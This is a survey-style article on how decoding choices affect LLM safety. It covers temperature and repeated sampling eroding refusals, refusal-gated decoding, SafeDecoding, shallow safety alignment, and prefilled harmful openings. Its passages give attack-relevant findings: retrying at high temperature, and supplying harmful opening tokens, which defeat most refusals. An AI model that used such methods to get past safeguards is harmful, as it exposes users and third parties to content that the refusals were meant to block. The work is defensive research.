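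An attacker needs only one compliant answer, so Larsen also estimated how many attempts that would take. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. The median expected number of attempts for these was two, which means that half of them complied at least 50% of the time. An ordinary test would probably have caught those, so the median does little to support Larsen's view that repeated attempts are a danger even for requests that models usually refuse. Twenty answers are too few to measure compliance that occurs once in thousands of draws, which requires other methods.

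### How far one answer can stand for many

Most safety benchmarks ask each question once. To test how reliable this is, Larsen compared the label of a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label over all five seeds at the same temperature. The single label matched the majority for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With three seeds instead of one, agreement at temperature 1.0 rose to 94.8%. When Larsen pooled all 20 answers across temperatures, a single answer matched the overall majority 92.5% of the time.

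Larsen recommends one sample per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This works for finding out what a model usually does, but it works less well for safety testing. Under majority voting, a request that gets 17 refusals and 3 detailed harmful answers counts as a refusal, and taking more samples only makes that label more certain.

As with repeated greedy runs in general, the high agreement at temperature 0 says little about a product that runs at temperature 1.

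### Refusals at temperatures above 1

Writers who want unusual text sometimes raise the temperature well above 1. Howard and colleagues tested how this affects refusals in seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The 2,650 prompts came from the public test sets JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. About half were harmful, and many of the harmless ones looked suspicious. For each prompt, the researchers generated one greedy answer and then ten sampled answers at each of three temperatures (1.0, 1.5 and 2.0).

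Three judge models classified each answer as a refusal or not by vote, and a separate filter caught incoherent text. Three of the researchers also labelled 50 answers by hand. The models' vote matched the researchers' majority label on 45 of them. The other five were classified as refusals by the models but as attempts to answer by the researchers.

At temperature 2, models still gave a coherent refusal to an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. But when each prompt was sampled ten times, at least one sample was a coherent answer that didn't refuse for 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, a common default, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%.

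These percentages cover only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so they include lost refusals but not gained ones. Refusal rates over all harmful prompts changed less. On WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 8% of its greedy refusals at temperature 2, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell only from 73.7% to 71.9%. On XSTest, Gemma-4-E2B refused slightly more harmful prompts at temperature 2 than under greedy decoding. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest drop, from 88.3% to 78.7% on WildJailbreak, partly because of incoherent text.

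Fewer refusals can also be an improvement, because models refuse some harmless prompts by mistake. Gemma-4-E4B answered 71.0% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts under greedy decoding and 76.6% at temperature 2.

Raising the temperature changed the wording of refusals more than their number. Howard and colleagues sampled responses to harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding. The share that opened with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. Coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, since most of the other samples refused in less standard words. A tester who counts refusals by searching for stock phrases would therefore mistake many high-temperature refusals for compliance.

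Neither study isolates the effect of truncation, because Larsen switched it off and Howard and colleagues used one fixed rule for each model. But Howard and colleagues' results with Llama-3.1-8B show why truncation matters. With top-p at 0.9, the model's default, a filter flagged 70.5% of its answers as incoherent at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. When they switched the model to p-less sampling, which sets its cutoff from the probability distribution, its text became readable again.

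Truncation can thus affect refusals in opposite ways. It can delete a compliant opening, as in the earlier example, or keep a compliant answer coherent enough to be useful. A study that varied only the truncation rule could show which effect is larger.

### Refusal-gated decoding

The remedy that Howard and colleagues propose, refusal-gated decoding, uses greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse and random sampling to write everything else. It works as follows:

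1. The server starts a greedy answer to the prompt, called the probe.
2. After each token, a program compares the probe with a list of known refusal openings. The probe stays compatible if it could still grow into one of them (as "I" could become "I cannot") or if it already begins with one.
3. If the probe becomes incompatible, the server discards it and samples an ordinary answer to the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
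4. If the probe reaches its end while still compatible, the user receives it as the answer.

Step 3 is a small rollback that erases a few tokens before anyone reads them. Because the sampled answer starts again from the prompt alone, its probabilities are exactly those of ordinary sampling. The server keeps its computations on the prompt, so restarting takes little extra computation.

The list combines a published set of refusal phrases, a few handwritten ones, and 2 to 20 openings learned from each model's own refusals. A learned opening qualified only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals.

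With the gate, the average share of refusals under greedy decoding that remained refusals at temperature 2 rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. The table gives the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1, no gate | Temperature 2, no gate | Temperature 2, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
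| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

For every model, the gated figure at temperature 2 is below the ungated figure at temperature 1. On prompts that the model doesn't refuse, the gate added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time, since most probes fail within about three tokens. Writing out a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the time. A variant predicts the greedy decision from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and often skips the probe. It cut the added time to at most 0.5%, though for six of the seven models that figure excludes the time taken to make the prediction.

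Most of the remaining failures come from refusals with unusual wording. Qwen2.5-7B often redirects the user without explicitly refusing ("I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice"), and the gate missed 20.3% of its greedy refusals. The server then sampled an answer to each of those prompts, and about a fifth of the answers were not refusals. The gate would also miss refusals that begin by complying and decline later, but these made up only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals.

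The gate preserves the model's greedy decision, whether right or wrong. It offers no protection if the greedy answer complies with a harmful request, and if the greedy answer refuses a harmless question, everyone who asks it in those words gets the refusal. The gate also never turns a refusal into an answer, so the model can still refuse by chance after a prompt passes the gate. With the gate at temperature 2, Gemma-4-E4B answered 68.5% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, compared with 71.0% under greedy decoding and 76.6% under ordinary sampling.

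With the gate, as with greedy decoding, a small change in the logits can sharply change the chance of compliance. Suppose again that a refusal has logit 4, a compliant opening 3.9 and everything else 0. At temperature 2, ordinary sampling picks the compliant opening 45.6% of the time, but the gate always returns the refusal. If a rewording raises the compliant opening to 4.1, the probe no longer begins as a refusal, so the server samples instead and the chance of compliance rises from zero to 48.1%.

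### Reweighting tokens towards safety

Other methods change the next-token distribution itself. SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs a second copy of the model with extra safety training. For the first few tokens of an answer, it raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the safer copy than under the original model, and lowers the probability of those that are less likely. The original model then generates the rest of the answer alone. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding gets a similar contrast from one model by running it with two learned prompts, one that encourages safe answers and one that encourages harmful ones.

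Unlike the gate, these methods can make a model refuse a request that it would have answered greedily. Howard and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with their gate on Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2:

| Share of prompts | SafeDecoding | Refusal gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 70.9% | 91.9% |
| Harmful JailbreakBench prompts refused | 99.7% | 92.3% |
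| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts answered | 33.9% | 86.4% |

SafeDecoding blocked more harmful requests but also refused most of JailbreakBench's harmless ones. The comparison covers only one model. The safer copy used for SafeDecoding was a version of the slightly older Llama 3, so a closer match might do better.

The choice between the two approaches depends on whether the model's decisions about what to refuse under greedy decoding are good enough to keep. Howard and colleagues argue that developers should settle what a model refuses during training or in a separate filter, and that the only role of decoding should be to stop temperature from overriding that decision. An operator who has to deploy a model that complies too readily has more reason to accept SafeDecoding's extra refusals.

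### Which settings users can still change

Some major providers no longer let users choose the temperature of their strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which turns off reasoning before an answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so users of those two models can't adjust either setting.

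According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the limits described earlier also apply to the company's strongest models. Anthropic has tightened its rules quickly. For Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025, it still let a request set either temperature or top-p, but not both. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also fixes the temperature of Kimi K2.6 on its own service, and fixes top-p at 0.95.

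A service may accept a request with a forbidden setting and ignore the setting. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 requests sent through it succeed even if they specify a temperature, but the value has no effect. A tester could set the temperature to zero, collect varying answers, and wrongly report them as the results of greedy decoding.

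Fixed settings stop an attacker from raising the temperature to 2, and testers and users get answers under the same conditions. Answers are still random, though, so someone who gets a refusal can ask again. In the tests by Howard and colleagues, ten tries at temperature 1 got past some refusals in every model. Fixed settings also prevent outside researchers from comparing temperatures, and only the provider can add a refusal gate, because the gate needs a greedy probe that customers can't run.

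Some refusals from these services don't depend on the main model's sampling. Claude Fable 5.2 runs alongside safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request, and Anthropic lets programmers send some declined requests to another model automatically. A tester who measures only such a service's refusal rate can't tell how much of it comes from the main model's sampling.

The measurements in both studies apply most directly to people who run open models on their own machines. These users control every decoding setting and can choose the high temperatures at which Howard and colleagues saw the largest losses. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Howard and colleagues switched off reasoning in the models that have it. A reasoning model samples a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This gives chance more opportunities to affect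 whether the model refuses, but it also gives the model more text in which to detect a harmful request. Neither study measured which effect is stronger.

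## How the first words of an answer steer the rest

A chat model computes the distribution for each token from the text so far. If it draws an unlikely opening, that text looks like the start of a different kind of answer, and the model continues from there instead of returning to its usual answer at the next token. In the earlier example, the model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" about one time in 21. The rest of that answer then depends on how answers that open with "Sure" usually continue.

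### One token as evidence

Suppose that 4.2% of the model's answers to the request help, that 90% of those open with "Sure", and that 1% of the refusals do too. "Sure" then opens 4.7% of all answers, as in the example, and 80% of the answers that open with it help, so drawing that one token raises the chance of help from 4.2% to 80%. This follows from conditional probability, whatever happens inside the model. The size of the increase depends on how much more common the opening is in helpful answers than in refusals. If both began with "The" equally often, drawing "The" would not change the chance of help.

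*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a "forking token" if replacing it with another would lead to a very different outcome. The paper finds these tokens by putting alternatives at a given position, sampling continuations of each, and comparing how often each final answer comes up.

An unlikely token also makes the next distribution more spread out. The surprise of a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and the entropy of a distribution is the average surprise of a token drawn from it. In the harmful-request example, the entropy is 0.27 and "Sure" has a surprise of 3.07, about 11 times the expected level. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) added tokens of different probability ranks to a fixed text in Llama-3.1-70B and computed the entropy of the distribution that followed. The more a token's surprise exceeded the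 expected level, the more the entropy rose. It also rose when they shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern that normally follows a surprising token, so the link appears to be causal.

One odd draw therefore makes another more likely. The second can move the answer toward compliance or back toward refusal, because a wider distribution after "Sure" may also make "but I can't" more likely.

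### Shallow safety alignment

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that the safety part of this further training can take a shortcut by changing the next-token distribution mainly at the first few tokens of an answer. They called the result shallow safety alignment.

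They tested Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The safety-trained versions refused in very uniform words. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The base models, which had no safety training, mostly complied. But when the researchers supplied a refusal phrase as the start of the answer and let the base model continue, most of the harmful answers disappeared:

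| Supplied opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who begin to refuse usually go on refusing. Safety training could therefore teach a model little more than how to begin a refusal and still produce a model that passes ordinary tests.

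The table shows that such a shortcut would work, but not that real safety training takes it. To check that, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained model with its base model at each position $k$ of an answer, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

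Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ are the two models' next-token distributions. The divergence is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a base model gives the refusal a probability of 10%, the compliant opening 80% and everything else 10%, and safety training changes these to the 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% of the example. The divergence at that position is then about 1.9.

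Qi and colleagues generated harmful answers to the 330 instructions with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, then computed the divergence at each token of those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. So once several tokens of a harmful answer are in place, the safety-trained model's predictions are much closer to those of a model without safety training.

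When the chat version of Llama-2-7B was given the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to 42.1% after five harmful tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, and after that the rate levelled off. Even after forty harmful tokens, more than two in five answers were not harmful, so the opening strongly influences the rest of the answer but does not determine it.

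Ordinary training puts little pressure on the probabilities of later tokens. Suppose that before safety training "Sure" had a probability of 60%, and the next two tokens of a harmful answer had probabilities of 90% and 80%. If training lowers only the probability of "Sure", to 4.7%, the probability of all three tokens falls from 43% to 3.4%. That looks like a large improvement in any test that counts harmful answers, but whenever the model draws "Sure", the other two tokens still follow 72% of the time.

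Qi and colleagues give two reasons why models seldom learn in training to recover from a harmful opening. When models learn from answers written by people, the examples almost never begin harmfully and then refuse, because people don't write that way. When models learn from scores on their own answers, they soon open nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so they rarely produce a harmful opening that could get a bad score. Recovery training adds artificial examples of answers that begin harmfully and then refuse.

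An experiment with ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) gives more direct evidence that the first tokens matter. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens of an answer and a weak one on later changes, the rate rose to only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The test was less informative for Gemma because its rate stayed near 2% with or without the penalty.

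However, a random draw that drops the stock refusal phrase is much less serious than one that picks an opening that clearly belongs to a compliant answer. In the temperature tests described earlier, a higher temperature removed many of Qwen2.5-7B's stock refusal phrases, but most of the answers without one were still refusals.

### Why confident later tokens teach a model little

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why training concentrates on the first tokens even when the examples contain whole refusals. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean the tendency of next-token prediction to stay consistent with the text so far. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of answers if, for each answer and any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives every next token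 in the answer a probability above $1 - \epsilon$.

Training changes a model's weights by following a gradient, which measures how the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) responds to a small change in each weight. The usual loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, and the size of its gradient with respect to that token's logit is $1 - p$. If the base model gives the opening token of a refusal a probability of 5%, this gradient is 0.95. If it gives a later token, such as "request" in "I cannot fulfill your request", a probability of 99%, the gradient is 0.01. The later tokens contribute little to training because the base model can already complete a refusal once it has begun.

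Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. At the start of safety training, for every position $t$ after $t_c$,

$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \right\rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The left side is the size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights $\theta$, and $C$ limits how strongly the logits can respond to the weights. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the gradient is less than about 14% of $C$. The proof extends to many training steps if each step is small enough. The more steps, the smaller each must be, so this condition also limits how far training can move the model.

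The assumption that later tokens are nearly certain is an idealization. Lyu and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions but settled nearer 0.5 than 1. They argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, and claim support only for a "soft" version of the assumption. But at 0.5 the square root in the bound equals 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that later gradients are small. The simpler calculation gives a pull of 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5, compared with 0.95 for an opening token with probability 0.05. The model should therefore learn later tokens more slowly than the opening, but it should still learn them, which fits the later divergence of about 0.5 rather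 than zero in Llama 3.1 8B.

*ConfPO* (2025) provides independent support from general preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Tokens that the model predicted confidently generally had smaller gradients. Training on those tokens alone did not make people more likely to prefer the model's answers, as estimated by a standard benchmark, while training only on tokens predicted less confidently worked better than training on all tokens.

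Bach and colleagues give a different account, in which the gradient weakens with position itself. An early token affects every later prediction, so many predictions contribute to how training adjusts the computations behind it, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction and depends on a longer context. A surprising token late in an answer should therefore produce a weak gradient by Bach and colleagues' reasoning, but a strong one by Lyu and colleagues'. The *ConfPO* result fits Lyu and colleagues' account better, but *ConfPO* sorted tokens by confidence and does not show how gradients vary with position.

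Later tokens also affect safety. At every step, Bach and colleagues compared the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model and lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more. After a harmful opening of four tokens, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general tests changed by less than two points, but the score for recognizing toxic language dropped by almost five. The affected tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so the method changes how the model writes in general rather than deleting a list of dangerous terms. It also requires running a second model alongside the first.

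The pattern also appears in diffusion language models, which start with blank positions and can fill them in any order rather than strictly left to right. *A2D* (2025) measured how far the safety-trained versions of such models diverged from the base versions on 150 harmful prompts. It found that safety training had its strongest effect in the early filling steps and a weaker one later. Text already in place seems to steer the rest, whatever its position.

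The same lock-in can occur later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues and *AdvChain* (2025) both found that text that begins safely may still turn harmful and stay that way.

### Whether newer training reaches deeper

Since 2024, researchers have tried to make safety training affect more of the answer, and some per-token measurements show that it can. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took copies of three open models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, that lacked the built-in safety training. They retrained these copies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one. Standard DPO uses the pairs in random order, while their version orders them from easy to hard. A pair is easy if the model's own answer before retraining is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the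 unsafe one. Training has three stages, and each stage measures progress against the model from the previous one.

Kumar and colleagues then took 200 unsafe answers and calculated how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token:

$$\delta_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{after}}(y_t)}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}(y_t)$ and $p_{\text{after}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the model gives the token at position $t$ before and after the safety training, given the same preceding text. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. In natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token therefore became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the curriculum. The total suppression over the answer was about three times as large with the curriculum as with standard DPO.

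Even the standard method therefore had a considerable effect well beyond the first tokens. But $\delta$ measures only one particular wording of a harmful answer, and a model can express the same content in other words. When an answer already began harmfully, the rate of harmful continuations fell by much less than the token probabilities did:

| Model | Standard DPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
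| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Kumar and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights and left tests on larger models to future work. In a separate comparison of three sizes of Qwen3, the curriculum's advantage on ordinary harmful prompts grew with model size, from 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion.

Safety training that makes a model reason about a request before answering can also spread its effect over more of the output. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that the trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the final answer on safety data, but is very low on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks around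 the token that states the decision, and then fades, so that the two again behave much alike. Writing the assessment first moves the decisive point from a stock opening to text that the model can base on the content of the request. Both papers describe new training methods, and *ShallowDefend* still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results at greater depths. The researchers measured how often models refused when part of a harmful answer was already there. With 25 tokens present, refusal rates in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, kept refusing for longer but refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with deeper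 safety training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training delays failure but does not prevent it. Their refusal counts are probably somewhat low, because they looked for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens and would have missed refusals in other words.

Reasoning models have more text in which to change course, but the start of their reasoning still steers them. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from them, which lowered their average safety score by 36.4%. When the models instead continued from 200 words by the safest of the five, the score rose by 91.7%. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that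 a safe start does not always last. Some reasoning models were inclined to refuse early in their reasoning but lost that inclination by the time they produced the answer.

### Openings that the model did not write

Most of the evidence on depth comes from open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Outsiders can't measure the divergence at each token for the leading commercial models, because they don't have the full probabilities of both the safety-trained model and its base model. Supplying the start of an answer has also become harder, since Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models reject requests that do so.

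Behavioural tests suggest that stronger models are less constrained by the opening words of an answer, at least on harmless questions. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as independent games and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same preference across seven rewordings, then inserted text in favour of the other option. When the inserted text was unfinished reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 turned away from the option that text favoured in 48.6% of cases, often without any sign that it recognised that it had not written the text.

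The result was weaker when the inserted text was about the first 25 words of the answer. In 28% of those cases, Claude Opus 4.5 continued in the direction of the opening but said, when asked afterwards, that some of the text was not its own. A preference about games is also a much weaker test than a harmful request, where safety training gives the model an additional reason to depart from the opening.

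These findings make the earlier experiments harder to interpret, because the harmful openings there also came from another model. G. and Lindsey found that each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own text than when reading text from any of the others. An inserted opening can therefore affect the next-token distribution partly because its style is unfamiliar, and a strong model may abandon the opening for that reason. An opening that a model samples itself is in its own style, so the 57% rate of harmful continuations in Llama-2-7B-Chat could be too high or too low for such openings.

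## Whether errors must grow with the length of an answer

A model that starts an answer badly often continues badly, and it cannot delete what it has written. Some researchers have concluded that long answers must fail. They argue that each token has a small chance of introducing a mistake that stays in the text, so the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. The best-known advocate of this view is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who presented it at a debate in March 2023 under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

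### LeCun's formula

A year later LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, repeated the argument. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If $e$ is the same for every token and the answer can never get back in, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, that gives 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the decay as a half-life of roughly $\ln 2 / e$, which is about 70 tokens when $e$ is 1% and 700 when it is 0.1%. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that plan an answer before turning it into text. In an interview the same year (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the independence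 of errors "a very strong assumption" but still described the drift as exponential.

The formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with success rate $s$ if each step succeeds with probability $p$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% success rate, raising the per-step accuracy $p$ from 99% to 99.9% extends the feasible task from 69 steps to 693. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on the size of $e$, and LeCun gave no measurement of it in his lecture.

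### The same problem in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a program learns by copying an expert's demonstrations. For example, it might learn to steer a car from recordings of a human driver. Most recordings show a car in the middle of its lane. A small mistake moves the program's car towards the edge, where the program has few examples to copy, so it steers worse and the car drifts further.

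Suppose the program errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in familiar situations and, after its first error, may err at every remaining step. Over $T$ steps it can make about $\epsilon T^2/2$ errors on average, compared with $\epsilon T$ if no error led to others. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1% and 100 steps, the averages are 5 errors and 0.1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound with this quadratic growth in 2010.

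Language models learn from demonstrations too. In basic training, they make every prediction from text that people wrote, but in use they predict from their own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits Bengio and colleagues with formalizing it in 2015. According to Sinha and colleagues, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy that same year, because it trains a model on its own outputs and can reward it for correcting them. Developers now train reasoning models this way, so the mismatch is probably smaller than it was when models learned only from human text.

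The imitation-learning result is about the number of errors in a run, whereas LeCun's formula gives the chance that a run has none. An error that causes others raises the number of errors but does not affect the chance of an error-free run, because that run already contains an error.

### What counts as an error

LeCun's formula does not require a single right answer, since he refers to a set of correct answers. That makes the definition of an error quite strict. A token is fatal only if no continuation could still produce a correct answer. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ is fatal, given that the answer could still be saved before it. The chain rule then gives an exact result:

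$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

This version doesn't assume that errors are independent. It gives exponential decay only if the average of $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level as the answer gets longer. If $e_t$ were 1% at the first token and fell as $1/t^2$, an answer of any length would be correct more than 98% of the time.

Fatal tokens are also rarer than visible slips. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model writes "Sydney. No, that's wrong, it's Canberra." "Sydney" is not fatal if the tester grades only the final answer, but it is fatal if the tester accepts no false statements. Putting the rate of ordinary slips into LeCun's formula treats every slip as fatal. Arbuzov and colleagues cite the writer Gwern's objection that models correct themselves partway through a text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors only accumulate.

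Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of recovery at each step. If the model leaves the track 1% of the time and, once off it, returns with probability $r$ at each token, the probability of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $r$ at 10%, this is 91% for any very long answer, while LeCun's formula gives 37% after only 100 tokens. Miranda wants to test whether this describes real systems with a checker better than the exponential does, but has not reported results.

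A theorem from July 2026 may look like a proof that recovery cannot help. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, considers the probability $F$ that an output of $L$ tokens ends up within a chosen distance of a reference answer, and proves that

$$F \le \gamma(L)\, e^{-\epsilon L}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the minimum chance that the next token alone takes the output beyond the permitted distance, and $\gamma(L)$ is a factor of at most 1 that shrinks as earlier errors add up. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, a 1,000-token output succeeds at most 37% of the time.

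The proof assumes that adding tokens to two texts never brings them closer together, so, as Majumdar explains, later tokens do not undo an earlier error. It also assumes that $\epsilon$ stays above zero at every step. LeCun's critics dispute both assumptions, so the theorem is not evidence against their view. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the measure of distance. It holds for a count of false statements, because "Sydney" stays in the text, but not for a measure based only on the final answer, because the text moves back towards the reference when the model writes "Canberra". Majumdar also shows that an ideal checker would slow the decay by repairing the text from time to time.

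### A few risky tokens

Most tokens in an answer are easy. After "The capital of Australia", the word "is" carries almost no risk, while the name of the city can be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore use two error rates, one for $k$ key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

The table assumes a 1% error rate for key tokens and zero for all others. Under that assumption, an answer with ten key tokens is correct about 90% of the time, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. The effect of length on accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the number of key tokens, $k$, grows with length.

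| Key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 9% of them | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Always ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that $k$ grows more slowly than the length and may stop growing, since even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. Their main measurement doesn't support this. It comes from a study in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context, a share they describe as stable. If the share is stable, $k$ grows in proportion to length, as in the second row, and the decay is slower but still exponential. Also, a mistake in a token that depends on distant context wouldn't necessarily ruin the answer.

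Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates on the same benchmark, and that they argued for their decay curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data. Their model is a good reason not to assume that every token carries equal risk, but it doesn't establish how reliability changes with length.

### Errors that lead to more errors

When errors are not independent, a long answer may be more or less reliable than it would be if they were. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, give the example of a ten-item list, such as a bill of materials, in which each item is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole list is right 35% of the time. They call this calculation an "intuition pump" and did not measure how errors correlate. They suggest that the true figure could be lower when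 errors cluster, because one wrong assumption invalidates everything that depends on it.

When errors cluster, the lists that contain errors have more of them, but more lists are fully correct. If the ten items are always all right or all wrong together, and each is right 90% of the time, the whole list is right 90% of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, published in October, describe a cascade with a recurrence. Let $q_t$ be the probability of failure at step $t$, $\bar q$ the probability when everything before was right, and $c$ the strength of the effect of earlier errors:

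$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j$$

Each step adds $c\,q_t$ to the failure probability of the next one, so the errors grow like compound interest:

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

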